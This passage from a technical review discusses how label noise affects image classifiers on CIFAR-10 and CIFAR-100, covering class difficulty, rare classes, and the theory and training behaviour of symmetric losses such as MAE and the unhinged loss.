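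This result, from a larger, pretrained network, supports the idea that easy classes overfit. It provides little evidence about under-learning, because a class that the network fails to fit even in training can have both a small gap and poor accuracy. The smaller gap for cats therefore does not mean that the network classified cats better than trucks.

Laakom and colleagues also prove an upper limit on each class's gap. For a pair of images, one from the training set and one held back, the limit depends on how much the difference between the network's losses on them reveals about which one it trained on. Across the classes, the measured gaps rose in proportion to this limit. The limit measures a form of memorisation in each class, but for all training images, not just the mislabelled ones.

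In *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained an 18-layer residual network with cross-entropy on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, whose labelling errors were made by people. They selected images whose average loss over the first 30 epochs exceeded 1.2, which corresponds to a typical labelled-class probability below 0.3. These included both dogs labelled correctly and cats mislabelled as dogs. The low confidence on the dogs is partly a result of this selection, so the direction of change is more informative. For the real dogs, the probability of "dog" rose faster than that of any other class, while for the mislabelled cats, "cat" rose slightly faster than "dog". The network was learning these dogs slowly, which fits the 2019 account of a hard class. The comparison does not include an easy class such as frog.

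Class-dependent noise complicates any comparison between classes, because they start with different shares of wrong labels. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) describes a 28-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 until it made no training errors, after some airplane labels had been changed to "automobile". When 40% of the airplane labels were changed, the network called roughly 40% of new airplanes automobiles. The two percentages roughly matched at every flip rate. The network's predictions on new images also matched the label noise when 20% of each class's labels were changed to one randomly chosen class and 30% to another. *How Does Heterogeneous Label Noise Impact Generalization in Neural Nets?* (2021) found that noise confined to some classes did not affect accuracy on the classes with clean labels.

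These results suggest that a class is hurt mainly by errors in its own labels. Human annotators' errors do not follow the 2019 division into easy and hard classes. Wei and colleagues found that annotators swapped truck and automobile labels in about 25% to 30% of cases, although automobile was one of the easy classes under uniform noise. A class ranking from uniform noise may therefore not hold on CIFAR-10N.

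Indirect evidence comes from training methods that keep only low-loss examples, on the assumption that their labels are probably right. *Learning with Imbalanced Noisy Data by Preventing Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) reports that hard classes usually have larger losses. Clean examples of rare classes can even have higher losses than mislabelled examples of common classes. *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection* (2024) found that the selected examples were unevenly spread across classes and became more uneven during training, because the network improved most on the classes it already selected well. On the skin-lesion images in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), one such method scored zero on two rare classes.

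Group size affects calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy, even with methods built to resist label noise. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) tested such methods on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with a larger and a smaller group of images. Calibration held up for the larger group while fewer than 25% of the labels were wrong, but it suffered even at low error rates for the smaller group, which made up 30% of the data. The classes in the 2019 experiment were the same size, so rarity cannot explain the gap between cat and frog, but it would widen such gaps in many real datasets.

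By contrast, *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (2021) compared whole tasks instead of classes and found that noise reduced accuracy more on the easier tasks. As noise increased, accuracy fell faster on a cat-versus-dog task (97.8% with clean labels) than on a medical task (87.7%). Three tasks of graded difficulty built from CIFAR-100 showed the same trend. However, each task had its own network, whereas the cat and frog classes in the 2019 experiment shared a network in which cats also had to compete with the classes they resemble.

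## Why hard classes lose more than easy ones

Uniform noise affects the labels of every class equally, yet cats lost far more accuracy than frogs in the 2019 experiment. Wang and colleagues attribute this to hard classes looking like other classes, which leads the network to give those other classes a fairly large probability even when every label is right. Uniform noise then shrinks the right class's lead in probability by the same proportion for every image, so a class that starts with a small lead can lose it more easily.

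### How uniform noise flattens the labels

Take a group of images that look alike to the network, and let cₖ be the share of them that truly belong to class k. For unmistakable frogs, c is 1 for frog and 0 for everything else. For blurry pictures of small furry animals, it might be 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. An image can end up with the label k in two ways. Either it belongs to class k and keeps its label, which has probability (1 − η)cₖ, or it belongs to another class and moves to k, which has probability (1 − cₖ) · η/(K − 1). Adding the two and collecting the terms in cₖ gives

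noisyₖ = η/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) · cₖ

In a group of similar images, each class's share of the noisy labels is its clean probability, scaled down, plus a constant that is the same for every class. With ten classes and 40% noise, the scaling factor is 0.556 and the constant is 0.044. The average cross-entropy over the group is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal these shares, so a network that gave similar images the same prediction would end up predicting those shares.

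| Image | Clean: top two | Clean lead | 40% noise: top two | Noisy lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmistakable frog | 1.00, 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60, 0.04 | 0.56 |
| Cat that resembles a dog | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.43, 0.21 | 0.22 |

The scaling factor is positive below a noise rate of (K − 1)/K, so the order of the classes does not change. A network that learned the noisy shares exactly would classify as well as one trained on clean labels. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that only uniform noise guarantees this for every classification problem, although the noise rate may differ from image to image. If every image clearly belongs to one class, it is enough for the right label to be more common than any other single label.

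Zhu and colleagues checked the prediction on simulated two-class data and on MNIST. Accuracy stayed close to the best possible until the noise rate reached 50% with two classes and 90% with ten, then dropped sharply. A ResNet-50 trained end to end on CIFAR images with noisy labels lost accuracy as the noise increased. But when they trained only a linear classifier on fixed features from a pretrained network, accuracy barely changed. Uniform noise therefore lowers accuracy because the number of examples is limited and the network can fit them one at a time, not because the labels favour the wrong class.

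### How many examples the right class needs

A simple voting model, which is an illustration and not a published result, turns these leads into numbers of examples. Suppose a classifier looks at N similar training images and picks the most common label among them. Count +1 for each label that names the best class, −1 for each that names the runner-up and 0 for any other. If s is the sum of the top two probabilities and d is their difference, one label contributes d on average, with variance s − d². After N labels the expected lead is Nd and its standard deviation is √(N(s − d²)). Requiring the lead to be at least two standard deviations gives

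N = 4(s − d²)/d²

| Image | s | d | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frog, clean labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Frog, 40% noise | 0.64 | 0.56 | about 4 |
| Cat, clean labels | 1.00 | 0.40 | 21 |
| Cat, 40% noise | 0.64 | 0.22 | about 48 |

(For the frog with clean labels, the formula gives 0 because the labels never disagree and one is enough.) The figure of 4 is too low because the calculation treats the vote as a bell curve, which is crude for so few labels, and ignores the other eight classes. With four labels, the vote picks frog about 83% of the time. Reaching 98% takes about ten labels, and the cat still needs several times as many.

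The theory of Zhu and colleagues also supports this. They define the relative signal strength of an image, κ, as the smallest ratio of the noisy lead to the clean lead over the competing classes. Under uniform noise κ is the scaling factor, 0.556 in this example, for cats and frogs alike. Their limits on the extra errors caused by noise are proportional to (1/κ)√(1/n) for n training examples, so keeping the limit the same takes 1/κ², or 3.2, times as many examples. In the voting model, the cat needs only 2.3 times as many, because 36% of the noisy labels are neither cat nor dog and add no scatter to the comparison between the two. Noise therefore multiplies the number of examples needed by a similar factor for all images, but that number was already large for cats and negligible for frogs. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images of each class, and nobody knows how many of them count as similar for a given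 network.

This argument relies on the network pooling similar examples, whereas a network that memorises does something closer to copying the label of the nearest example. The next table, from the same voting model, shows how often the vote picks the most likely class, with ties broken at random.

| Labels in the vote | Frog: clean → 40% noise | Cat: clean → 40% noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% → 60% | 70% → 43% |
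| 10 | 100% → 98% | 90% → about 79% |
| Very many | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

With ten labels the cat loses much more than the frog, but with one label the frog loses more. This may explain the evidence that easier tasks suffer more from noise, which seems to contradict the 2019 class plots. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* gives another explanation, that a few more misplaced examples have little effect where classes already overlap, whereas a mislabelled example from a well-separated class has a large effect. In the voting model, hard classes lose more while the network still averages over similar images, and easy classes lose more once it has thoroughly memorised the labels.

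*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) formalises the difference between pooling and copying. In its setup, an image appears l times in the training data, and each appearance gets its own noisy label. Ten similar CIFAR-10 cats that annotators labelled separately are a rough example. A classifier counts as memorising if it predicts each label as often as that label occurs among the l copies. On frogs with 40% noise, such a classifier is right 60% of the time on average, however many copies there are. Liu proves that two standard remedies that change the loss to compensate for noise very probably beat memorisation when l is large, but have a real chance of doing worse when l is small. Wrong labels on common images also account for more of the total harm, because such images appear more often at test time.

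### Why easy classes may overfit first

The classes that resist noise best in the voting model were the ones whose accuracy fell late in the 2019 runs. This may be because cross-entropy weights each example's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability of the example's label, so an easy class's clean examples stop contributing early.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 frogs have wrong labels, and the network still gives those labels a probability near 0. Once the 600 clean frogs reach p = 0.95, they supply a total push of 600 × 0.05 = 30, while the mislabelled frogs supply nearly 400, about 13 times as much. Cats are a harder class, so with the same class size and noise rate, their clean examples might still be at p = 0.5. The totals are then 300 and nearly 400, a ratio of about 1.3. Further training on the frogs does little except fit the wrong labels, whereas the clean cats still supply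 more than 40% of their class's push and keep improving the features that separate cats from dogs. On this account, frogs enter the memorisation phase while cats are still in the learning phase.

A network that treated all frogs alike would settle at p = 0.6, the balance point from the truck example. Clean frogs can average 0.95 only if the network has already begun to tell them apart from the mislabelled frogs by their individual details. The ratio of 13 to 1 therefore describes how lopsided the gradients become once memorisation is under way. Memorisation could start earlier for frogs because they reach the balance point sooner.

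*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves a two-stage version of this for a small two-layer convolutional network. Each input combines a signal that reveals the true class with random noise unique to that input. In the first stage, the network learns the signal faster than the noise and predicts the true class of every training example, clean or mislabelled. In the second, as the training loss approaches zero, what the network has learned of the noise outweighs the signal for a fixed share of the mislabelled examples, and it predicts their wrong labels. Unlike the earlier theorem about linear classifiers, this one also shows harm to predictions on new inputs. The test error ends up at least half the smaller of the two classes' noise rates, although the test inputs in that result deliberately contain noise patterns from the training set.

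The proof supports the order of events, but it gives both classes equally strong signals, so neither is easier. The claim that easy classes reach the second stage first is still a hypothesis, though it is consistent with the gradient theory. Wang and colleagues did not compare the gradients of clean and mislabelled examples class by class. Doing so would help show whether frog accuracy falls late in training because the model memorises more wrong labels for frogs than for cats, or because it has more accuracy to lose on frogs.

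### What a confidence of 0.5 means

The flattening formula also weakens one piece of evidence for under-learning, the average confidence of about 0.5 on correctly labelled cats. This average is not far below 0.6, the highest an ideal cross-entropy output can reach under 40% uniform noise. By the formula, a noisy probability of 0.5 corresponds to a clean one of 0.82.

That is close to the accuracy of at most about 80% that the same network seems to have reached on cats with clean labels. The probabilities of 0.05 to 0.1 for the other classes correspond to clean values of 0.01 to 0.10, which are plausible for cats that partly resemble dogs, deer or birds. A network that had learned cats about as well as the one trained on clean labels could therefore produce these averages. The low test accuracy is much better evidence of under-learning, because noise of this kind should not change which class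 gets the highest probability.

Comparing confidence between losses is no more reliable. With symmetric cross-entropy, the same average for cats rose to 0.95, far above the ceiling, so the network does not reproduce the proportions of the noisy labels. Its higher test accuracy shows that it classifies better, but the 0.95 alone does not, because a network that had memorised its clean training images could produce the same average.

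### When wrong labels fall on look-alikes

Uniform noise takes a little of each class's lead and spreads the errors over every other class. Class-dependent noise can put all the errors on the runner-up. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, give the example of annotators who call wolves huskies at a steady rate, whatever the background or angle of the photograph. For two classes the flattening formula becomes

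noisy = (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) · clean + ρ₋

where "clean" and "noisy" are the probabilities of the first class, ρ₊ is the share of its examples that receive the second label, and ρ₋ is the share that moves the other way.

The standard CIFAR-10 flips swap cat and dog labels. At a rate of 40% in each direction, the scaling factor is only 0.2. For the cat that resembles a dog, the probabilities of the labels "cat" and "dog" go from 0.70 and 0.30 to 0.54 and 0.46, so the lead shrinks from 0.40 to 0.08. In the voting model, this cat now needs about 620 similar examples, compared with 48 under uniform noise at the same rate. Even an unmistakable cat needs 96. A frog needs only one, because the flips don't change frog labels.

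Flips in a single direction can do more harm. The same rule relabels 40% of birds as airplanes but no airplanes as birds. An image that is 0.7 bird and 0.3 airplane then has the label "bird" with probability 0.42 and "airplane" with probability 0.58. The wrong class is now more likely, and more data would only make the network more confident in it. "Bird" remains the most likely label only for images whose clean probability of being a bird is above 83%. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues assign a signal strength of zero to images whose most likely noisy label is wrong, and they prove that no method trained only on the noisy labels can guarantee good results on them. Birds and cats were both hard classes under uniform noise, so this standard test adds most of its difficulty to classes that were already hard.

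Human errors seem to change the most likely class much less often. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues trained one linear classifier on clean CIFAR-10 labels and another on the noisiest human labels, 40% of which are wrong, and compared their estimated probabilities. They conjecture that the most likely class differs between the clean and noisy labels for no more than about 4% of images. For most images, then, the problem would still be that the most likely class leads by less, as with uniform noise.

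Labeling errors that depend on the image tend to fall where the correct label's lead is already small. Islam and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a bird that comes to look like a frog among plants as they add random pixel noise, so that "frog" becomes a plausible label. *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* compares errors of this type, generated by imperfect classifiers, with uniform noise at the same rate. Most training methods did worse with the image-dependent errors on two-class tasks, but most did better on CIFAR-100, and results on CIFAR-10 were mixed. The paper's explanation is that with two classes the errors gather around the only boundary, whereas with many classes they stay among similar classes and leave the other boundaries intact. Average accuracy over 100 classes can therefore be higher even when accuracy on the most similar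 pairs is lower.

### Rare classes

A class can also be hard because it has few examples. Uniform noise does extra harm to such a class because it receives more wrong labels from large classes than it has correct ones. Suppose nine classes have 5,000 images each, the tenth has 500, and 40% of all labels are wrong. The rare class keeps 300 correct labels and receives 2,000 wrong ones, so 87% of the images labeled as that class belong to other classes. For each large class, the figure is about 38%. The noise also makes the classes look more balanced than they are, since the rare class appears to have 2,300 images and each large class 4,800, a twofold difference instead of the true tenfold one. *Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data* (2022) also distinguishes the true class sizes from those the labels show.

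Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested a version of CIFAR-100 with classes of unequal size. When half of all labels were wrong, the share of wrong labels was 36.0% in the largest classes, 56.9% in the middle group and 72.8% in the smallest. They also report results for plain cross-entropy without a large pretrained model. When the largest class had ten times as many images as the smallest, accuracy fell from 48.5% to 26.2% as the noise rate rose from 10% to 50%. With a hundredfold difference, it fell from 31.8% to 14.2%, a smaller drop in points but a larger share of the starting accuracy (55% against 46%). *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* found a similar trend on two binary classification tasks. With the total number of images held fixed, wrong labels did more damage as the classes became less equal.

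Label errors are also harder to find in rare classes, because correctly labelled examples there can have high losses too. *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021) attributes this to networks learning large classes first and tending to mistake rare examples for members of those classes. *LiLAW* (2025) cites a proof that correctly labelled examples usually have lower losses than mislabelled ones, but the proof only compares examples with the same given label. *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (2026) reports that methods for telling rare examples from mislabelled ones are inadequate when noise is heavy.

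The smallest classes do not always lose the most, though. Li, Ling and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on matching images with text, on the unequal version of CIFAR-100. With half the labels wrong, accuracy dropped from 86.2% to 79.6% on the largest classes but only from 82.9% to 78.8% on the smallest. The overall accuracy with noisy labels, 79.5%, matches their result for a loss that corrects for class size, so that correction may have protected the smallest classes. Pretraining probably helped too, since CLIP classified 64.4% of the test images correctly before fine-tuning.

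## Symmetric losses and what their noise tolerance guarantees

Under uniform noise, the right class is still the most likely label for every image, but a network trained with cross-entropy on a limited dataset eventually fits the individual wrong labels. One response is to choose a loss for which the wrong labels cancel out on average. Ghosh and colleagues worked out which losses have this property. They call a loss noise-tolerant if minimising its risk under noisy labels gives a classifier with the same error rate on clean data as minimising its risk under clean labels. The risk is the average loss over every example that could occur, not just those in a training set.

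### The symmetry condition

As a formula, the symmetry condition is that the values of a loss L over the K possible labels add up to the same constant C for every prediction:

L(1) + L(2) + … + L(K) = C

Here L(k) is the prediction's loss if the label were k. For MAE, which equals 2(1 − p), these losses always sum to 2(K − 1), or 18 for ten classes, because the predicted probabilities add up to 1.

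Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its total over all possible labels depends on the prediction. With ten classes, a prediction of 0.1 for each gives a total of 23.0. A prediction of 0.91 for one class and 0.01 for each of the others gives 41.5, and the total keeps growing as the network becomes more confident. Squared error, the sum of squared differences between prediction and label, is not symmetric either, but its total for ten classes always lies between 9 and 18.

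Ghosh and colleagues expected this limit to make squared error more robust than cross-entropy, and it was more robust on images. At 60% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, squared error reached 52.6% accuracy, close to MAE's 53.3% and far above cross-entropy's 30.8%. But on three of their four text datasets, squared error did about as badly as cross-entropy or worse.

### The proof for uniform noise

Take an image whose clean label is y. Under uniform noise it keeps this label with probability 1 − η and receives each of the other labels with probability η/(K − 1). Its expected loss is

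(1 − η) · L(y) + η/(K − 1) · [sum of L(k) over the other labels]

For a symmetric loss, the sum in brackets is C − L(y), so the expected loss becomes

(1 − η) · L(y) + η/(K − 1) · [C − L(y)]

Collecting the terms in L(y) gives them the factor 1 − η − η/(K − 1), which simplifies to 1 − ηK/(K − 1). Averaging over all images then gives

**noisy risk = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) · clean risk + ηC/(K − 1)**

The factor and the constant are the same for every classifier, so as long as the factor is positive, the classifier with the lowest clean risk also has the lowest noisy risk. For MAE with ten classes and 40% noise, the factor is 0.556 and the constant is 0.8. The noisy risk is then 0.8 for a perfect classifier, 0.91 for one with a clean risk of 0.2, and 1.8 for one that gives every class a probability of 0.1.

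Lemire Paquin and colleagues describe the same noise as a mix of untouched and randomly redrawn labels. Uniform noise at 40% is equivalent to leaving 55.6% of the labels alone and redrawing the other 44.4% at random from all ten classes, including the right one. Under a symmetric loss, the average loss on a randomly drawn label is C/K whatever the network predicts, so the redrawn labels don't change which prediction has the lowest expected loss. Under cross-entropy, the average loss on the redrawn labels is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability.

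The factor is positive only while η is below (K − 1)/K, or 90% for ten classes. At exactly 90%, each of the ten labels is equally likely for every image, so the labels carry no information and every classifier has the same noisy risk. Above 90%, the factor is negative, and minimising the noisy risk selects the worst classifier. At 80% noise the factor is 0.111, so a difference in clean risk between two classifiers is only a ninth as large in the noisy risk, and a limited dataset may be too small to detect it.

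Ghosh and colleagues calculate how much uniform noise weakens the guarantee when the training set is finite. Statistical theory gives a bound, ε, on how far a classifier chosen from n clean examples can fall short of the best one in its family. With uniform noise the bound becomes ε/(1 − ηK/(K − 1)), which for ten classes is 1.8ε at 40% noise and 9ε at 80%. But ε is small only when n is much larger than the number of examples that the family can fit under every possible labelling. For a network that can memorise its whole training set, the bound is too loose to be informative.

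The proof doesn't depend on how clearly the classes differ, so it covers cats that resemble dogs as well as unmistakable frogs. By the flattening formula, cross-entropy would also classify both correctly if the network learned the noisy label shares exactly. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels (2021)* calls losses like cross-entropy "strictly proper", meaning that their risk is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the label shares in the data. With unlimited data and a network flexible enough to learn those shares, a symmetric loss is no more accurate than cross-entropy under uniform noise.

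Symmetric losses have a clearer advantage when the classifier is restricted. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise (2015)* recounts a 2010 proof by Long and Servedio for two-class linear classifiers. They constructed data that a straight boundary separates perfectly, but on which minimizing any of a broad group of convex losses, including two-class cross-entropy, gives a classifier no better than guessing at any uniform noise rate above zero. The guarantee for symmetric losses holds for any family of classifiers, including linear ones.

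### Class-dependent noise and the need for zero clean risk

When wrong labels go mostly to particular classes, the sum over the other labels no longer appears as a single block, and the proof needs more assumptions. Ghosh and colleagues require three things besides symmetry:

- No single label may cost more than C/(K − 1), which is 2 for MAE.
- In every class, the correct label must be more common than any one wrong label.
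- The best classifier must have a clean risk of exactly zero.

Let Tᵧₖ be the probability that an image of class y receives label k. If we replace L(y) with C minus the other losses, the expected noisy loss of an image becomes a constant minus the sum, over the wrong labels k, of (Tᵧᵧ − Tᵧₖ) · L(k). Each Tᵧᵧ − Tᵧₖ is positive, so the noisy loss is lowest when every wrong label has the highest possible loss. A classifier with zero clean risk achieves this on every image, because when L(y) is 0, the other K − 1 losses must add up to C, which requires each of them to be at its maximum.

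Confusable classes break the zero-risk assumption. In the earlier example, where images are birds 70% of the time and airplanes 30% of the time, no prediction has an average MAE below 0.6, even with clean labels. When the flips relabel 40% of birds as airplanes, 58% of these images are labeled "airplane". Predicting "bird" with certainty then gives an average MAE of 1.16, and predicting "airplane" with certainty gives 0.84, so the classifier that minimizes MAE predicts "airplane". The failure comes from the overlap between the classes, because the noise is within the permitted limits (60% of birds keep their label).

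Minimising MAE also removes the uncertainty from the prediction. The average MAE is linear in the predicted probabilities, so it is always lowest when the model puts full confidence in the most common label. Cross-entropy would also favour "airplane" here, but with a probability of 0.58. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) proves for two classes that the minimiser of a symmetric loss is not enough to recover the class probabilities.

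The same paper gives a guarantee for two classes with different noise rates that does not require zero clean risk. It applies to the balanced risk, which weights the two groups of labelled examples equally in total. In the bird and airplane case, if the classes start out the same size, the flips leave 7 "airplane" labels for every 3 "bird" labels. Dividing 58% by 7 and 42% by 3 makes the value for "bird" the larger one again. The method corrects for the imbalance the flips create without needing to know the noise rates.

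Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that zero clean risk is a restrictive condition but report that MAE performs well without it. In their test on CIFAR-10 with class-dependent noise, MAE reached 61.4% accuracy and cross-entropy 49.0%. Ghosh and colleagues generated the flip probabilities at random, so mislabeled images did not necessarily get the label of a similar class. Lemire Paquin and colleagues used the standard flips, such as bird to airplane and cat to dog, and found the opposite. At a 40% flip rate, MAE reached 58.7% and cross-entropy 75.4%. The two experiments also used different networks, but the bird example would lead us to expect this reversal.

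### Why the minimiser is not the whole story

The theorem compares classifiers by their risk, but training minimises the average loss on a fixed set of examples, each with one fixed label. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, a network that classifies every training image correctly and with full confidence has a training MAE of 0.8, because each wrong label contributes a loss of 2. A network that has memorised every label, right and wrong, has a training MAE of 0. So for a sufficiently flexible network, memorising the labels is the global minimum of training MAE, just as it is for cross-entropy.

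If a large network trained with MAE avoids memorising wrong labels, the reason must lie in the path that training takes. The theorem does not describe that path or how long training takes. Ghosh and colleagues warn that MAE trains slowly because its gradient quickly becomes small. Zhang and Sabuncu found that a residual network trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels converged much more slowly with MAE than with cross-entropy and ended up less accurate.

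### How MAE weights examples

MAE has a slope of −2 with respect to p for all p. Multiplying the slope's magnitude by the softmax factor p(1 − p) gives an example weight of 2p(1 − p), compared with 1 − p for cross-entropy.

| p | Cross-entropy weight | MAE weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Zhang and Sabuncu's statement that MAE "treats every sample equally" is true of its slope in p, which is the same for every example. Its effect on the logits depends on p, peaking at p = 0.5 and falling towards zero on both sides, so an example has almost no influence when the network gives its label a probability near zero.

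In the earlier worked example, with 600 clean examples at p = 0.9 and 400 mislabelled ones at p = 0.02, the mislabelled examples outweighed the clean ones by about 6.5 to 1 under cross-entropy. Under MAE, the total push is 108 from the clean examples and about 16 from the mislabelled ones, a ratio of nearly 7 to 1.

This protection does not distinguish wrong labels from difficult images. A correctly labelled cat that the network takes for a dog, with p = 0.02, has a weight of only 0.04, the same as a dog mislabelled "cat" with the same p. MAE therefore removes much of the pressure to memorise wrong labels, but also to learn the hard examples of hard classes. Training with MAE also starts slowly. An untrained network with ten classes gives each label a p of about 0.1, where MAE's weight is a fifth of cross-entropy's. With 100 classes, a network trained with MAE barely learns at all.

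### Measuring the weights during training

In *A Curriculum View of Robust Loss Functions*, Ou and Zhang trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 and recorded the weight of every example at every step. They divided the average weight of the clean examples by that of the mislabelled ones, counting steps with a higher learning rate more heavily. A ratio above 1 means that clean examples influenced training more, on average, than mislabelled ones.

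| Noise | Cross-entropy: ratio | Cross-entropy: accuracy lost | MAE: ratio | MAE: accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% uniform | 0.39 | 15.5 points | 3.56 | 1.9 points |
| 40% uniform | 0.57 | 32.0 points | 3.33 | 4.4 points |
| 60% uniform | 0.77 | 50.9 points | 3.22 | 11.5 points |
| Human errors, 40% | 0.53 | 28.5 points | 1.32 | 10.4 points |

The ratio compares single examples, so the total push also depends on how many examples are clean. At 40% uniform noise, there are 1.5 clean examples for each mislabelled one. In total, the clean examples supplied about five times as much push as the mislabelled ones under MAE, but about 0.86 times as much under cross-entropy.

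Ou and Zhang also tracked the gap between the labelled class's logit and the others. For mislabelled examples, this gap kept rising under cross-entropy as the network gradually fit them, but it fell under MAE. They suggest that learning from clean examples lowers p for similar images with wrong labels, which reduces the weight of those images and makes the network even less likely to fit them.

The ratio is better for comparing losses at one noise rate than for comparing noise rates. Cross-entropy's ratio rises with the noise while its accuracy collapses, probably because the network fits the clean examples less well, which keeps their weights high. The ratio is also partly a result of robustness. MAE gives mislabelled examples little weight only while the network has not fitted them, and their weight grows if p starts to rise. Clean examples with p above 0.98 have less weight than mislabelled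 ones at 0.02, so MAE's advantage can disappear late in training. Ou and Zhang found that MAE memorises wrong labels if training goes on long enough.

MAE's advantage was much smaller for human errors, where its ratio was 1.32. With class-dependent noise, its ratio was 1.00, against 0.32 for cross-entropy. The network gives a plausible wrong label a moderate probability, and MAE gives the most weight to labels with moderate probability.

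### Why a symmetric loss cannot be both bounded and convex

MAE's small weight at low p is hard to avoid in a symmetric loss. A loss is convex if its slope never decreases as a logit rises. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, and its slope stays steep for badly misclassified examples. A nonnegative symmetric loss cannot be convex unless it is constant. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning (2021)* credits the two-class version of this result to du Plessis and colleagues in 2014.

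Lemire Paquin and colleagues give a short argument that covers any number of classes. By symmetry, the loss for one label equals C minus the sum of the losses for all the others. If every loss is convex, C minus that sum is concave, meaning it curves the other way. The loss for each label is therefore both convex and concave, so it must be a straight line. A sloping straight line eventually goes below zero, so a loss that is never negative must be constant.

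For two classes, *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* proposed such a straight line, the unhinged loss 1 − z, where z is the score in favour of the given label. The paper proves that, up to scale and an added constant, this is the only convex loss with a strong form of tolerance to uniform noise. The drawback is that the loss can fall without limit as the scores grow.

Convexity matters less for deep networks than for linear classifiers, because the mapping from weights to logits is nonconvex whatever the loss. In practice, the choice is between a bounded symmetric loss such as MAE, whose gradient vanishes on badly misclassified examples, and a convex symmetric loss, which has no lower bound.

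### The symmetric part of any loss

Lemire Paquin and colleagues proved in 2026 that every loss splits into a symmetric part and a part that does not depend on the label, and that the split is unique up to constants. The symmetric part is the loss minus its average over all labels:

symmetric part = L(y) − [L(1) + … + L(K)]/K

The average of the loss over the labels does not depend on the label, and subtracting it leaves a loss that sums to zero over the labels for every prediction. The split is unique because a loss that is both symmetric and independent of the label must be constant.

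For cross-entropy, the symmetric part is the average of all the logits minus the logit of the labelled class. In the first example, the cat photograph had logits of 2, 1 and −1, which average 0.67. The symmetric part is therefore −1.33 for the label "cat", −0.33 for "dog" and 1.67 for "truck", which add up to zero. The other part is 1.68 for all three labels, and its minimum is 1.10, when the network gives each class a probability of one third. Cross-entropy is thus the sum of a linear term that favours the labelled class and a term that favours equal probabilities.

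On average, uniform noise multiplies the symmetric part of cross-entropy by 1 − ηK/(K − 1) and leaves the label-independent part unchanged. At 40% noise with ten classes, this is equivalent to training on clean labels with a pull towards equal probabilities that is 1.8 times as strong. That pull makes the network less confident without changing which class is most likely.

The linear term alone is a multi-class version of the unhinged loss. Lemire Paquin and colleagues prove that, up to scale and an added constant, it is the only nontrivial convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike. Its example weight is 1 − 1/K at every value of p, or 0.9 with ten classes. Unlike MAE, which is robust because it gives less weight to examples the network gets wrong, the unhinged loss is robust because it keeps giving full weight to examples the network already gets right. In the experiments, each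 image's logits were divided by the length of the logit vector to stop them from growing without limit.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues also combined the two in a loss called α-MAE, in which α sets the share of MAE. The table shows the accuracy of an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

| Training labels | Cross-entropy | MAE | Unhinged | α-MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.5% | 88.8% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
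| 40% uniform | 69.7% | 84.3% | 86.2% | 88.2% |
| 80% uniform | 32.6% | 47.9% | 50.5% | 62.1% |
| Class-dependent, rate 40% | 75.4% | 58.7% | 76.6% | 77.0% |

MAE, the unhinged loss and α-MAE are all symmetric, so the theorem gives them the same guarantee under uniform noise. If training reached the theorem's minimiser, accuracy would not depend on the noise rate. In practice, all three lost more than 30 points of accuracy between clean labels and 80% noise, where they differed by up to 14 points. Symmetry helps, but how each loss distributes weight during training also matters a great deal.

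### Losses that are nearly symmetric

A loss can also be approximately symmetric. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures how close a loss is to symmetric with the variation ratio v, the steepest slope of the loss in p divided by its shallowest slope. MAE is a straight line in p, so its ratio is 1, the lowest possible. The exponential loss e⁻ᵖ has a ratio of e, about 2.72. Cross-entropy has an infinite ratio because its slope 1/p grows without limit as p approaches 0.

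After rescaling the loss so that its shallowest slope is 1, its total over the labels can differ between any two predictions by at most v − 1. Under uniform noise, the best classifier on noisy data then has a clean risk that exceeds the lowest possible by no more than

(v − 1) · η/((1 − η)K − 1)

For the exponential loss with ten classes, this limit is about 0.14 at 40% noise and 1.37 at 80%. The rescaled loss spans a range of only 1.72, so the guarantee is useful at 40% noise but nearly useless at 80%.

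A second result of theirs gives full noise tolerance without exact symmetry. It applies when v is no larger than the probability of the correct label divided by that of the most common wrong one. For ten classes under uniform noise, this threshold is 13.5 at a rate of 40% and 2.25 at 80%, so the exponential loss meets the condition at 40% but not at 80%. When the standard flips relabel 40% of cats as dogs, the threshold drops to 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the result covers only losses close to MAE.

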